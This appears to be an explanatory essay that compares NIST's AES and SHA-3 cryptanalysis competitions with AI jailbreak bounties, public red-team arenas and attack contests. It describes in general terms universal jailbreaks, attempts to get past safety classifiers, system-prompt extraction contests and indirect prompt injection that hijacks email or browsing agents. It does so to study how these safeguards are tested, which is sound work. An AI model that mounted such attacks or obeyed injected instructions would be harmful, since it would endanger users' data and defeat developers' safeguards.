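# Public cryptanalysis competitions and AI jailbreak bounties compared

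## Background: how the AES and SHA-3 competitions and the AI bounties work

A public cryptanalysis competition is a way to choose a standard for protecting data. The organiser collects designs from anyone, publishes them in full, and invites the public to break them. Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat a design with less effort than its designers claim is needed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the AES cipher in 2000 and the SHA-3 hash function in 2012 this way.

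An AI jailbreak bounty is an offer by an AI developer to pay outsiders who get past the safeguards on its models, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon. The main bounties date from 2024 onwards, and public attack contests have developed alongside them. Both borrow the cryptographers' idea that outsiders with a reason to attack will find flaws the designers missed. NIST used its competitions to choose among rival designs, whereas an AI developer wants to find weaknesses in its own product, which is often already on sale.

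### Ciphers, hash functions and the cost of brute force

A cipher uses a secret key to turn readable data (the plaintext) into unreadable data (the ciphertext), and anyone who has the key can turn it back. AES is a block cipher, so it works on one fixed-size block at a time. Its blocks are 128 bits (16 bytes) long, and its keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long. Only the key is secret, and everyone, including attackers, knows the method.

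All five AES finalists encrypt a block by applying a scrambling step repeatedly (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*). Each pass is called a round and mixes in new material that the cipher derives from the key. Rijndael, the design that became AES, has 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on the length of the key. A round replaces every byte by looking it up in a fixed table, shifts the rows of the block, mixes its columns, and combines the result with that round's key material. One round alone is weak because a change to a single byte of plaintext affects only four of the sixteen bytes. After two rounds it affects all of them, and the later rounds hide any remaining pattern. More rounds make a cipher safer but slower, and the finalists chose different numbers of them (Twofish has 16, Serpent 32). Cryptanalysts usually start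 by attacking a version with fewer rounds, then try to break versions with more.

In a key-recovery attack, the attacker uses some plaintext and the matching ciphertext to work out the key. Trying every key works on any cipher, but a 128-bit key can take up to 2^128 trials, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need roughly eleven trillion years to try them all. The same machine would exhaust the 56-bit keys of DES, the older US standard, in less than a tenth of a second. Bernstein (2024) counts DES as the product of the first cryptographic competition in *Cryptographic competitions*, and puts its key size first on his list of failures.

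An attacker can always try every key, so cryptographers measure other attacks against exhaustive search. A cipher with 128-bit keys should offer 128-bit security, meaning that the best attack needs about 2^128 basic operations, and designers publish such a figure as their security claim. Any attack that needs fewer operations counts as a break, even if it is impractical. For example, an attack that needed 2^120 operations would break this cipher, although it would take some 42 billion years on a machine performing 10^18 operations per second.

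A hash function takes an input of any length and, without using a key, returns a short string of fixed length called a digest. Digital signature software signs a document's digest rather than the document itself. If someone can find a harmless document and a fraudulent one with the same digest, a signature on the first is equally valid on the second. Two inputs with the same digest are called a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than digests, so a hash function is secure only if nobody can find one.

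Brute force is also the benchmark for hash functions. An attacker has to try about 2^n inputs to find one that produces a particular n-bit digest, but only about 2^(n/2) to find a collision, meaning any two inputs with the same digest. This is because 2^(n/2) digests form about 2^(n−1) pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^(−n), so the expected number of matches is about one half. A 256-bit digest therefore gives at most 128-bit security against collisions.

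SHA-1, the government standard of the early 2000s, has 160-bit digests, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^80 operations. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues described how to find one in about 2^69. According to the *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition* (Chang, Perlner and colleagues, 2012), that attack and the work that extended it led NIST to look for a new hash function.

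### The two NIST competitions

NIST modelled the SHA-3 competition on the AES competition, so both followed the same stages, but SHA-3 had far more entries and needed an extra elimination round.

| Stage | AES | SHA-3 |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement or draft rules | 2 January 1997 | 23 January 2007 |
| Call for designs | 12 September 1997 | 2 November 2007 |
| Candidates accepted | 15 on 20 August 1998 | 51 on 10 December 2008 |
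| Intermediate cut | none | 14 on 24 July 2009 |
| Finalists | 5 in August 1999 | 5 on 9 December 2010 |
| Last conference | April 2000 | March 2012 |
| Winner | Rijndael, 2 October 2000 | Keccak, 2 October 2012 |

NIST drew up its criteria for AES from public comments on its January 1997 announcement and from an open workshop that April, then asked for a royalty-free block cipher with a public design. The fifteen accepted designs came from companies and universities in twelve countries. In the first round, anyone could send NIST comments on them until 15 April 1999, and cryptographers presented and debated attacks at a conference in March 1999. The second round covered only the five finalists and ran until 15 May 2000. NIST's *AES Development* describes the invitation to comment as open to any aspect of the algorithms, including cryptanalysis, patents and recommendations about which one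 to choose.

NIST received 37 papers for the last conference and 136 sets of comments in the second round, and posted all of them on its website. The finalists' designers also attended the conference and answered criticism of their work.

The public had no vote in the decision, which a team of NIST security staff made after reading the papers and comments. Nechvatal and colleagues report that the team considered scoring each finalist by formula but rejected the idea, because many of the criteria were matters of judgement and commenters had never agreed on how to weight them. The team instead assessed each cipher as a whole, with security as the top priority. On at least one question, NIST's decision matched the majority view at the last conference, where most attendees favoured a single winner in a show of hands. NIST published a draft standard in February 2001, allowed another 90 days for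 comment, and published the final standard on 26 November 2001.

NIST received 64 submissions for SHA-3 and judged that 51 met its minimum criteria, which was a lot for a small research community to review. The first round lasted only seven months, and many of the 37 designs eliminated in it had either been broken or turned out to be slow. The remaining fourteen then had a year of public review, and the five finalists had more than a year and a half. Anyone could post an attack or a complaint to a public mailing list. Volunteers built much of the other infrastructure, including benchmarking projects and *The SHA-3 Zoo*, a website that listed the best known attack on each candidate. Its maintainers asked readers to send in any attacks they had missed.

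NIST also let designers fix their algorithms between rounds. The teams behind Grøstl and Skein made substantial changes in response to attacks on earlier versions, while the other three finalists changed little. Chang and colleagues write that by the end, no known attack threatened the practical security of any finalist, and any of the five would have been acceptable. NIST chose Keccak for its security, performance and difference from the existing SHA-2 family, and also gave some weight to its simple design.

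Both processes had flaws. Bernstein, who organised a later competition himself, points out that evaluators of AES wrongly declared its table lookups safe from timing attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from how long a computation takes. The mistake still causes trouble. He also complains that the SHA-3 rules made designers aim for 2^512 operations of security against one kind of attack, a uselessly high level that made the result larger and slower than necessary. Both complaints concern what the organisers asked people to test. He lists no failure in the core of AES, the mathematics that outside cryptographers spent nearly two years attacking.

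### Refusals, classifiers and the attacks on them

A chat model is first trained to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous body of writing that includes some material on dangerous subjects. The developer then trains it further to behave well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. If raters prefer a refusal whenever someone asks for help with a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse. Adversarial training adds known attacks to the training data so that the model still refuses when attacked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates this as effective but warns of persistent weaknesses. It gives only qualified support to "unlearning", which tries to suppress the dangerous knowledge itself but can fail under attack and damage other abilities.

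So a model trained to refuse dangerous requests often still contains the information needed to answer them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets around this training. Some jailbreaks work for a single question, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because someone who wants to build a weapon needs answers to many questions.

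Developers therefore add a second line of defence, a safety classifier. This is a separate AI system that screens what goes into the model and what comes out, and blocks whatever it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one way to build it. The company writes down in ordinary language which content is allowed and which is not, has a model generate many examples of both, translates and disguises them in various ways, and trains the classifiers on the result. It then tested its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% got through without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

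That protection required 23.7% more computing. In January 2026 Anthropic described a two-stage successor that needs less. A very light check, which reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every conversation. Only suspicious ones go on to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together because an answer in code may look innocent without the request that set up the code. The extra computing fell to about 1%, and on a month of real traffic the system blocked 0.05% of harmless requests.

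The last figure is included because a classifier that blocked everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Every developer therefore gives up some safety to reduce wrongful refusals, much as a cipher designer uses fewer rounds to gain speed. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model cautiously, so they block some requests that the company would rather allow.

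The AI side has no equivalent of 2^128, however, because no theory links a model's training to the number of attempts its refusals should withstand. A chatbot comes with test results instead of a claim like a cipher's, which an attacker can prove false, so the organiser of a bounty has to invent the standard that attackers must meet.

Unlike a jailbreak, which the user attempts, an indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and the user is the victim. It became a serious problem once developers began to sell agents, AI systems that browse the web, read email and act on a user's behalf. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or message for an agent to read during an ordinary task. NIST, which also calls this agent hijacking, lists stealing the user's private data and running malicious code as typical aims. Agents are vulnerable because they receive both instructions and data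 as text and can mistake one for the other.

### Bounties, arenas and one-off contests

Outsiders can attack these systems for money in three settings, which differ mainly in who gets in.

Private developer bounties admit people by application. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (Anthropic, August 2024) announced one for universal jailbreaks, run through HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes. *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (Axios, 2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's announcement mentions an earlier invitation-only scheme for safety flaws in its released models. These programmes started with closing dates and have become permanent. Anthropic (2025) moved its testers straight from a bounty on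 unreleased classifiers to one on its new Claude Opus 4 model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) covered a single model, and ten months later OpenAI (2026) turned a successor bounty into a standing programme that moves on to each new model. Participants at both companies sign non-disclosure agreements. They receive a fixed set of forbidden questions and try to find one technique that gets the model to answer them all.

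A public arena is open to almost anyone and tests many models side by side. The best known belongs to Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company that tests models for the large developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 challenges since September 2024, with 147 models and 8.5 million conversations. Contestants do not know which model they are attacking. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company redesigned the platform in October 2026, partly to train beginners. The developers of the models under attack often sponsor the prizes. Gray Swan also runs private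 arenas for them, where participants are vetted and bound by non-disclosure agreements. These arenas are more like a developer's bounty than like the public platform.

A one-off contest opens a target to the public for a short time. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, spent a weekend attacking chatbots from several companies. In a February 2025 demonstration, Anthropic put one model behind its new classifiers and gave anyone a week to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company left the classifiers unchanged throughout so that every contestant faced the same system, though in live service it would have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

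Of the three, the arena looks most like a NIST competition, because it compares rival systems under common rules. However, it doesn't end with the selection of a standard, and it is much shorter. A typical arena challenge runs for weeks, while the public had about nine months to attack the AES finalists in the final round alone.

Developers have also begun to agree on terms. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

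| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Generative Red Team challenge, DEF CON |
| 8 August 2024 | Anthropic universal-jailbreak bounty |
| September 2024 | Gray Swan Arena |
| 3–10 February 2025 | Anthropic Constitutional Classifiers demonstration |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic bounty on Claude Opus 4 |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 bio bug bounty, start of testing |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI Bio Bounty Program |
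| 20 October 2026 | Gray Swan Arena, relaunch |
| November 2026 | Frontier Model Forum jailbreak rating framework |
| 16–27 November 2026 | Gray Swan Hazard Hunt |

### What an organiser has to decide

Anyone who runs a programme in either field, or has to judge what its results are worth, faces the same questions in roughly this order:

1. What exactly may people attack, and will it stay the same while they attack it?
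2. What counts as a break, and how serious is a given one?
3. What do the attackers get for their trouble?
4. Who may learn of a break, and when?
5. Who checks that a reported break is real, and how?
6. If nobody breaks the target, how much safer should anyone believe it to be?
7. What happens to the attacks and the results afterwards, and who can use them again?

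## Choosing the target: a fixed public design or a changing service

### What NIST asked designers to hand over

An entrant to either NIST competition had to supply enough material for a stranger to rebuild the design at home and attack it there. The rules for ciphers are in NIST's *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for the Advanced Encryption Standard* (1997). Those for hash functions, which follow them closely, are in NIST's *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for a New Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (2007). In both cases a complete package included:

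- a full written specification, with every equation, table and parameter
- a reference program in the C language
- test values, meaning inputs paired with the correct outputs
- the designers' estimate of the work needed to break the design, and their own analysis of known attacks
- signed statements about patents and rights of use

The test values let anyone who writes their own version of a cipher check that it is correct. One set for AES used a plaintext of all zeros and every key containing a single 1, so a 128-bit key gave 128 cases. NIST also wanted any intermediate values the cipher computed, such as the state of the block after each round, which are useful to a cryptanalyst working on a version with fewer rounds.

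In 1997 NIST only "strongly encouraged" designers to explain their choices, but by 2007 it required them to. SHA-3 entrants had to justify the number of rounds and say where each constant came from, because a designer could choose constants that create a trapdoor, a weakness known only to its maker. NIST also suggested that designers include an adjustable security setting, such as the number of rounds, and estimate the value below which attacks would become practical. Designers who offered no such setting were to supply a weakened version for people to practise attacking, if at all possible.

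The legal terms kept the designs available. NIST refused classified and proprietary submissions. SHA-3 designers agreed to worldwide royalty-free use during the competition, and afterwards if their design won. Those who lost got their rights back. Designers also agreed not to withdraw a submission after the deadline, so a team could not remove its design from public view once the attacks began to look dangerous.

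With this package, a cryptanalyst needs nothing more from NIST or the designers. They can set the key themselves, read the internal state after every round, remove rounds, and run as many trials as they can pay for. A computer that encrypts ten million blocks a second gets through 2^40 trials in about 30 hours. At one attempt a second, which is fast for a conversation with a chatbot, the same number would take some 35,000 years. The cryptanalyst needs no account, and nobody else sees the failed attempts. (Access was not quite universal at first, since NIST promised to post the AES submissions online only as far as US export rules allowed.)

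### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea that a cipher should survive publication is much older than NIST. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must rest on the choice of key alone and designers should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

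In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs argued on practical grounds that the French army should adopt only a method that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries could copy. The army used codebooks, and he thought an army that issued one to all its officers could lose a copy in any engagement, even if every officer were loyal. A key is short and easy to replace, whereas a new codebook has to reach everybody. He also expected officers who had studied codebreaking to make fewer of the blunders that give keys away.

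Kerckhoffs limited the argument to systems that many commanders would use indefinitely and could not change at will. He accepted that all sorts of ingenious arrangements would do for a brief exchange between a few people. AES clearly belongs in his main category, because millions of devices contain it and nobody can change them all in a week. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers is harder to classify, because it has an enormous number of users but the developer can replace its safeguards overnight.

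### Changes between rounds

A design that never changes is easy to study, but an organiser shouldn't reject a good one over a small, repairable fault. NIST accepted no modifications during the first SHA-3 round, "to avoid moving evaluation targets". Before the second round, only the designers could propose changes, which had to be minor and justified in writing. NIST would reject any change big enough to require a major re-evaluation.

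Some design changes make more of the earlier analysis obsolete than others. Keccak's designers raised the number of rounds from 18 to 24 when the design entered the second round of the competition, so each call to its central scrambling step took a third more computation. Existing attacks on versions with only a few rounds remained valid, so cryptanalysts lost very little work. A change to the round itself is more disruptive, because an old attack may no longer work and the new version has survived fewer attempts. John Kelsey, a member of NIST's hash team, noted in an August 2013 talk on the competition that cryptanalysts had studied the finalists to different depths (Kelsey 2013, *SHA3*). He rated the security margins of Keccak and BLAKE, another finalist, as the best.

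### The 2013 dispute over Keccak

In the same talk, Kelsey presented NIST's plan to standardise Keccak with different settings from the submission's. The dispute that followed is the best test in either field of whether a standard must be the exact design that people attacked.

Keccak divides its 1,600-bit internal state into two parts. It mixes a piece of the message into one part, whose size is called the rate, then scrambles the whole state and takes in the next piece. The message is never mixed directly into the other part, whose size is called the capacity. If an attacker finds two messages that leave the same values in the capacity part, they can choose the next pieces to cancel any difference in the rest of the state, which gives a collision. With a capacity of c bits, brute force finds such a pair in about 2^(c/2) steps. The designers claimed c/2 bits of security against all attacks,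 though a short digest can make some attacks easier. A larger capacity is safer but slows hashing because it leaves less room for each piece of the message.

In 2007 NIST asked for about n bits of security against finding an input that produces a given n-bit digest, which forced Keccak's designers to set the capacity at 2n. They considered this wasteful, because finding a collision in an n-bit digest takes only 2^(n/2) operations anyway, and wrote in *Yes, this is Keccak!* (2013) that they had done it to avoid disqualification. After talks with them, NIST proposed just two capacities, and the designers later offered a compromise. The table gives the capacities in bits.

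| Function | Submission | NIST's 2013 plan | Designers' compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA3-224 | 448 | 256 | 512 |
| SHA3-256 | 512 | 256 | 512 |
| SHA3-384 | 768 | 512 | 512 |
| SHA3-512 | 1024 | 512 | 512 |

Under NIST's plan, SHA3-256 would have taken in 1,344 bits of message at each step instead of 1,088, or 24% more. SHA3-512 would have taken in 1,088 instead of 576, or 89% more. In exchange, the work needed to find an input for a given SHA3-256 digest would have dropped from 2^256 to 2^128. Kelsey called this "a pretty big change from the submission". The theoretical computer science blog *Windows on Theory* reported the talk the same week. Its post *crypto day 4* (2013) called the news a bombshell and contrasted it with AES, where the differences between the winner and the standard had been "basically editorial".

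The plan came at a bad time, because documents leaked that year by Edward Snowden had shown that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had tried to weaken cryptographic standards. In *Will Keccak = SHA-3?*, Bruce Schneier (2013), one of the designers of Skein, called on NIST to standardise Keccak exactly as submitted because he worried that nobody would use a standard they did not trust. He did not believe that the NSA was behind the plan or that it made the function easier for the agency to break, and he thought the new balance of security and speed was better. He at first wrote that NIST had made internal changes to the algorithm, but corrected this a few days later.

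The designers had a strong technical defence. The scrambling step was the same, and anyone could reproduce the outputs of NIST's proposed functions by adding a few bits to the end of the message and running the reference code from the competition. The designers had published a security claim for every capacity and presented the capacity as an adjustable setting, as NIST had suggested in its call. The best attacks reached only 4 or 5 of the 24 rounds. AES, too, is a subset of Rijndael, which allows more block and key sizes. In *please dont weaken pre-image resistance of SHA3*, Kelsey (2013) argued that an attacker who cannot do 2^128 work gains nothing from the smaller capacity.

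The critics had a stronger case about the competition itself. NIST had warned entrants that it would treat any failure to meet the n-bit requirement as a serious attack, and SHA3-256 with a capacity of 256 would have failed to meet it. The other teams had designed their functions to meet the old requirement and might have built faster ones if they had known NIST would drop it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who found the technical case for the change convincing, asked Schneier whether he would have designed Skein differently. In *Sha3*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Fairbrother (2013) objected that the competition should have chosen one function, whereas Keccak was a way of making functions, some of them far too weak.

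Kelsey replied from a personal email address because a US government shutdown had closed NIST and he was not allowed to work. He said that NIST had received almost no comments on its plan for months, then overwhelming opposition within three weeks. The technical objections did not convince him, but he saw "pretty much zero chance" of NIST issuing a standard that most cryptographers were uncomfortable with. In *A concrete proposal* (2013), the Keccak team also called NIST's plan technically fine and offered its compromise to improve public acceptance.

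NIST went back to the original capacities. *The new SHA-3 is the old SHA-3* (Heimes, 2013) told programmers about the reversal in early November, and the final standard of August 2015 uses the values in the table's first column. NIST kept the faster setting in two additional functions, SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, which produce digests of any length. Their capacities are 256 and 512 bits, and the numbers in their names are their target security levels.

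I think NIST's plan was the better engineering, and Bernstein later blamed the restored requirement for making SHA-3 too slow. But someone who had followed the competition could accept the submitted Keccak based on the published attacks alone. To accept the new settings, they also had to follow an argument about capacities or trust an agency they had just learned to distrust. Organizers should remove a bad requirement before the call goes out, because removing it afterwards looks suspicious even when the change is harmless.

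### A hosted model as a target

In most AI bounties, the model runs on the developer's computers, and an attacker can only send it text and read what comes back. Whether a jailbreak works depends on three things the attacker can't see: the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training), the classifiers around it, and the system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before every conversation). The developer can change any of these without notice. It can also read the attempts and close the attacker's account.

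A changing service makes failed attacks hard to interpret. If an attack works on Monday and fails on Thursday, the attacker may have been lucky on Monday, or the developer may have retrained a classifier in between. Two people who join the same bounty three months apart may be attacking different systems, so an outsider can learn little about either system by adding up their failed attempts.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants free access to a special version of the service, which reflects the model and classifiers live on the company's most advanced model. They may use it only for authorised attacks. Testers therefore don't pay for each attempt, and they have a legitimate place to send requests that might get an ordinary customer banned. The target also changes whenever the live system does, so Anthropic learns about the safeguards it is relying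 on at the time, which is what a company with a product on sale most needs to know.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) narrowed its target in another way, by covering the model only in Codex Desktop, the company's desktop application for programming. Applications were open from 23 April to 22 June 2026. The same model can have different instructions and filters in different products, so "GPT-5.5" alone would have been an ambiguous target. But the results apply only to Codex Desktop, and someone who uses GPT-5.5 through another product can't assume that it has the same protection.

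Kerckhoffs would have objected in part to the secrecy. Users probe a popular chatbot all day and learn a little from every refusal about where the filters are, so a developer would be unwise to count on the filters staying secret. Petitcolas reads Kerckhoffs more generally as advising that secrets should be few and easy to replace. A system prompt or a classifier is fairly easy to replace, but the model's weights are not. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without its classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer could not respond as a cipher's user can, by changing the key.

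### Four contests with a fixed or open target

Some organisers have given attackers a target closer to a NIST candidate. They fixed different parts of it and gave up different things to do so.

The event closest to an attack on a published claim was held at DEF CON in August 2024. The target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's weights and training data. A second open model, WildGuard, acted as its filter. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports in two days. They looked for flaws, defined by the organisers as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. In practice this meant attacking the model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how well. The card stated, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups,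 according to an account that the winner of the prize for best single submission wrote for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. One bad answer could not refute that claim, so participants had to show a failure rate.

The winner's first successful attack got round the filter by switching between languages. The winning entry was less like a jailbreak and showed, with 20 different prompts, that OLMo would readily summarise laws that did not exist. The organisers added a warning about professional advice to the model card. The model stayed the same, but on the second day the organisers created a harder tier that required hundreds of samples, and began to insist on English because the judges had struggled with Japanese and Korean. Anyone can still download OLMo and repeat the tests, but the results apply to a model that, as the winner notes, was less advanced than GPT-4 even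 then.

A contest held earlier that year for SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning, came closest to NIST's format because the entrants supplied the targets. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. In the first phase, teams could write instructions and add output filters to stop a model from revealing a secret string in its system prompt. In the second, teams tried to extract one another's secrets. Attackers got past every defence at least once. The organisers published more than 137,000 attack conversations and the software for running the contest, so researchers can test new defences against old attacks. However, guarding a short string is a much narrower task than refusing to help with weapons, and a defence that works well for one may be useless for the other.

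Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, which ran from December 2024, tested indirect prompt injection. Contestants wrote emails to an imaginary user with an AI assistant that read them, and tried to make the assistant send an email the user had not asked for. The organisers protected the assistant with several known defences. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report 208,095 distinct attacks from 839 participants in *LLMail-Inject*, and released the attacks and the contest's code. The task resembles a real product more closely than the SaTML task does, although the assistant existed only for the contest and no real mailbox was at risk.

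The SaTML and LLMail-Inject contests each used one model with downloadable weights (Llama 2 and Phi-3, respectively) and one hosted by OpenAI (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini). Researchers can rerun the attacks on Llama 2 and Phi-3 as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights. They can rerun the attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini only while OpenAI offers the same versions, so publishing the code preserves only part of the experiment.

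In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-20b and invited the public to find new flaws in it through Kaggle, a website for data science contests, with a prize fund of $500,000. Contestants could report up to five problems each and had to supply prompts that the judges could use to reproduce the results. OpenAI promised to publish a report and a set of tests based on the confirmed findings. Contestants could run the model on their own machines and look inside it, which gave them the same freedom as a cryptanalyst.

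Of the four targets, only gpt-oss-20b was also a real product. People were already building on it, and OpenAI could not recall the copies, so a flaw in it would persist much as a flaw in AES would. The contest's relevance to ChatGPT is less clear, because it tested a small model on its own, whereas OpenAI's hosted models are larger and have classifiers around them.

### Would an open target help misusers?

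One objection to copying NIST is that publishing an AI target can do harm. When NIST published a candidate cipher, it gave away no secrets, because the cipher was not yet protecting anything and its future users would choose their own keys. Publishing the weights of a capable AI model would give its dangerous knowledge to anyone able to retrain it. Publishing only the classifiers would be less drastic, but an attacker could test attacks on a private copy, unseen by the developer, until one got through, and then use it once on the live service.

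One reply, based on the four contests, is to use a target too weak to be dangerous or a goal that harms nobody. For example, a stolen random string is worthless, and an email sent from an imaginary user's account reaches nobody. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested the danger directly by training the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

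A stand-in target works well for studying methods of attack and defence, but less well for deciding whether a particular product is safe. A weak model may resist an elaborate attack because it can't follow the instructions, so the same attack could succeed against a stronger model. A weak model may also comply but produce useless answers, which leaves open whether the attack would extract anything useful from a better one. A contest about secret strings doesn't test a classifier trained to recognise questions about pathogens. If an attack does carry over to stronger models, the stand-in was not entirely harmless, because the published attack now works on systems that can do harm.

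An organiser can also fix a target without publishing it, as Anthropic did when it left its classifiers unchanged for the week of its 2025 demonstration. If the developer stores a copy of that version, it can later test whether an old attack worked or whether a new defence would have stopped it. Outsiders can't run those tests because the developer keeps the weights private. For the most dangerous capabilities, though, a fixed but private target may be as close to NIST's arrangement as a developer can safely get.

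## Defining a break and grading its severity

### How cryptographers measure an attack

Cryptographers call a design broken when someone finds an attack cheaper than its security claim, so recognising a break is mostly arithmetic. They describe an attack with four numbers:

- time, usually counted in full encryptions by the cipher under attack
- data, the number of matching plaintext and ciphertext blocks the attacker needs
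- memory, the amount the attacker has to store
- rounds, the part of the design that the attack covers

They then compare the time with that of the best generic attack, one that works on any design of the same size. For a cipher, the generic attack is trying every key. The table below makes this comparison for some attacks on AES. The figures for five rounds, six rounds and related keys come from *A possible intrinsic weakness of AES and other cryptosystems* (2010), and those for eight and ten rounds come from *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011).

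| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Data (blocks) | Time (encryptions) | Times cheaper than brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 5 of 10 | 2^11 | 2^40 | 2^88 |
| AES-128 | 6 of 10 | 2^32 | 2^72 | 2^56 |
| AES-128 | 8 of 10 | 2^88 | 2^125.34 | 6.3 |
| AES-128 | 10 of 10 | 2^88 | 2^126.18 | 3.5 |
| AES-256, related keys | 14 of 14 | 2^119 | 2^119 | 2^137 |

The five-round attack is practical. It needs 2,048 blocks and a little over a day of computing. Attacking six rounds takes about four billion times as long, and the attacks on eight and ten rounds are barely faster than brute force.

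The attack on AES-256 looks far worse, but it requires the attacker to see data encrypted under several keys that differ in ways they have chosen, whereas a normal user picks one key at random. Bogdanov and colleagues say this is rarely practical and that cryptographers have not considered it a threat to the use of AES. Anyone making a security claim therefore has to state what the attacker may do as well as how much work they need.

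Sometimes an attack is better than another on one measure and worse on a second. The same paper lists another attack on eight rounds of AES-128 that is about 1.3 times faster than the one in the table but needs 2^102 units of memory instead of 2^8, so anyone who had to run one of them would choose the slower one.

### The biclique attack on full AES-128

For more than a decade after NIST chose Rijndael, the best attacks on AES-128 with a single unknown key stopped at seven rounds. The 2011 attack was the first to cover all ten. It extends an older method called meet-in-the-middle, which works as follows:

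1. The attacker arranges a group of keys in a square grid, with 2^d rows and 2^d columns.
2. They look for a value inside the cipher that depends only on the key's row when they compute forwards from the plaintext, and only on its column when they compute backwards from the ciphertext.
3. They compute forwards once for each row and backwards once for each column. If the two values disagree for some row and column, the key at that position is wrong.

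When d = 8, an attacker can test 65,536 keys with 512 partial computations. But AES mixes in its key so thoroughly that a suitable value exists only across a few rounds.

A biclique covers some of the remaining rounds with a set of internal states and ciphertexts in which every key in the grid links one particular state to one particular ciphertext. The attacker can build one for the last three rounds of AES-128 with little computation. They get the key holder to decrypt the ciphertexts, then check whether any key in the grid links one of the resulting plaintexts to the right state across the first seven rounds. For this check, they do the full computation only for one row and one column of keys, store the results, and recompute only the parts that differ for each of the other keys.

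The attack still tests every key, but does only about a quarter of the usual work on each. Bogdanov and colleagues' summary puts the total at 2^126.1 encryptions (their table gives a more exact, slightly higher figure). Trying all 2^128 keys in full takes about 3.7 times as many. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 2.9 trillion years with the attack, instead of eleven trillion.

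The attacker would also need the victim to decrypt 2^88 chosen blocks with the same key, which is about 5 × 10^27 bytes. Bernstein puts all internet traffic around the time of the AES competition at roughly 2^58 bytes a year. At that rate, sending the attacker's data would take 17 billion years. Later work reduced this requirement without making the attack much faster. In *Bicliques with Minimal Data and Time Complexity for AES* (Bogdanov, Chang and colleagues, 2014), a computer search over the most promising attacks of this type found one that needs only two known blocks and 2^126.67 encryptions. The fastest took 2^125.56 encryptions but used every possible block.

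By the usual definition, AES-128 is broken, because it offers 126 bits of security against this attack instead of 128. The discoverers opened a talk by suggesting that people might want to rename AES-128 "AES-126", but they also wrote that the attack did not threaten the practical use of AES in any way. When The Register (2011) used "broken" in a headline, outraged readers wrote in, and the site added a note explaining the cryptographers' definition.

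The strict definition is useful because nobody has to agree on how much damage an attack does before calling it a break. It also draws attention to weaknesses while they are still harmless. However, readers can learn very little about danger from the word "broken" alone. Bernstein gives two much worse examples. The designer of the hash function MD5 conjectured in 1992 that finding a collision would take 2^64 operations. Cryptanalysts publicly refuted this 12 years later, and attackers eventually used MD5 collisions in the Flame malware. SIKE was a candidate in a later NIST competition, and researchers needed 11 seconds to break a version designed for 2^256 security. All three designs count as broken, so a user deciding whether to replace one needs to know how much computation the attack takes.

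### SHA-3 and the cost of an excessive claim

An organiser who compares designs on speed has to set a minimum level of security, because weaker designs tend to be faster. Bernstein's example is RSA, a public-key system whose security depends on the length of a number. In a pure speed contest, 512-bit RSA, which attackers can break, would beat 1,024-bit RSA. If every design has to reach the same security level, the fastest one leaves users the most room to add rounds or longer keys as protection against future attacks.

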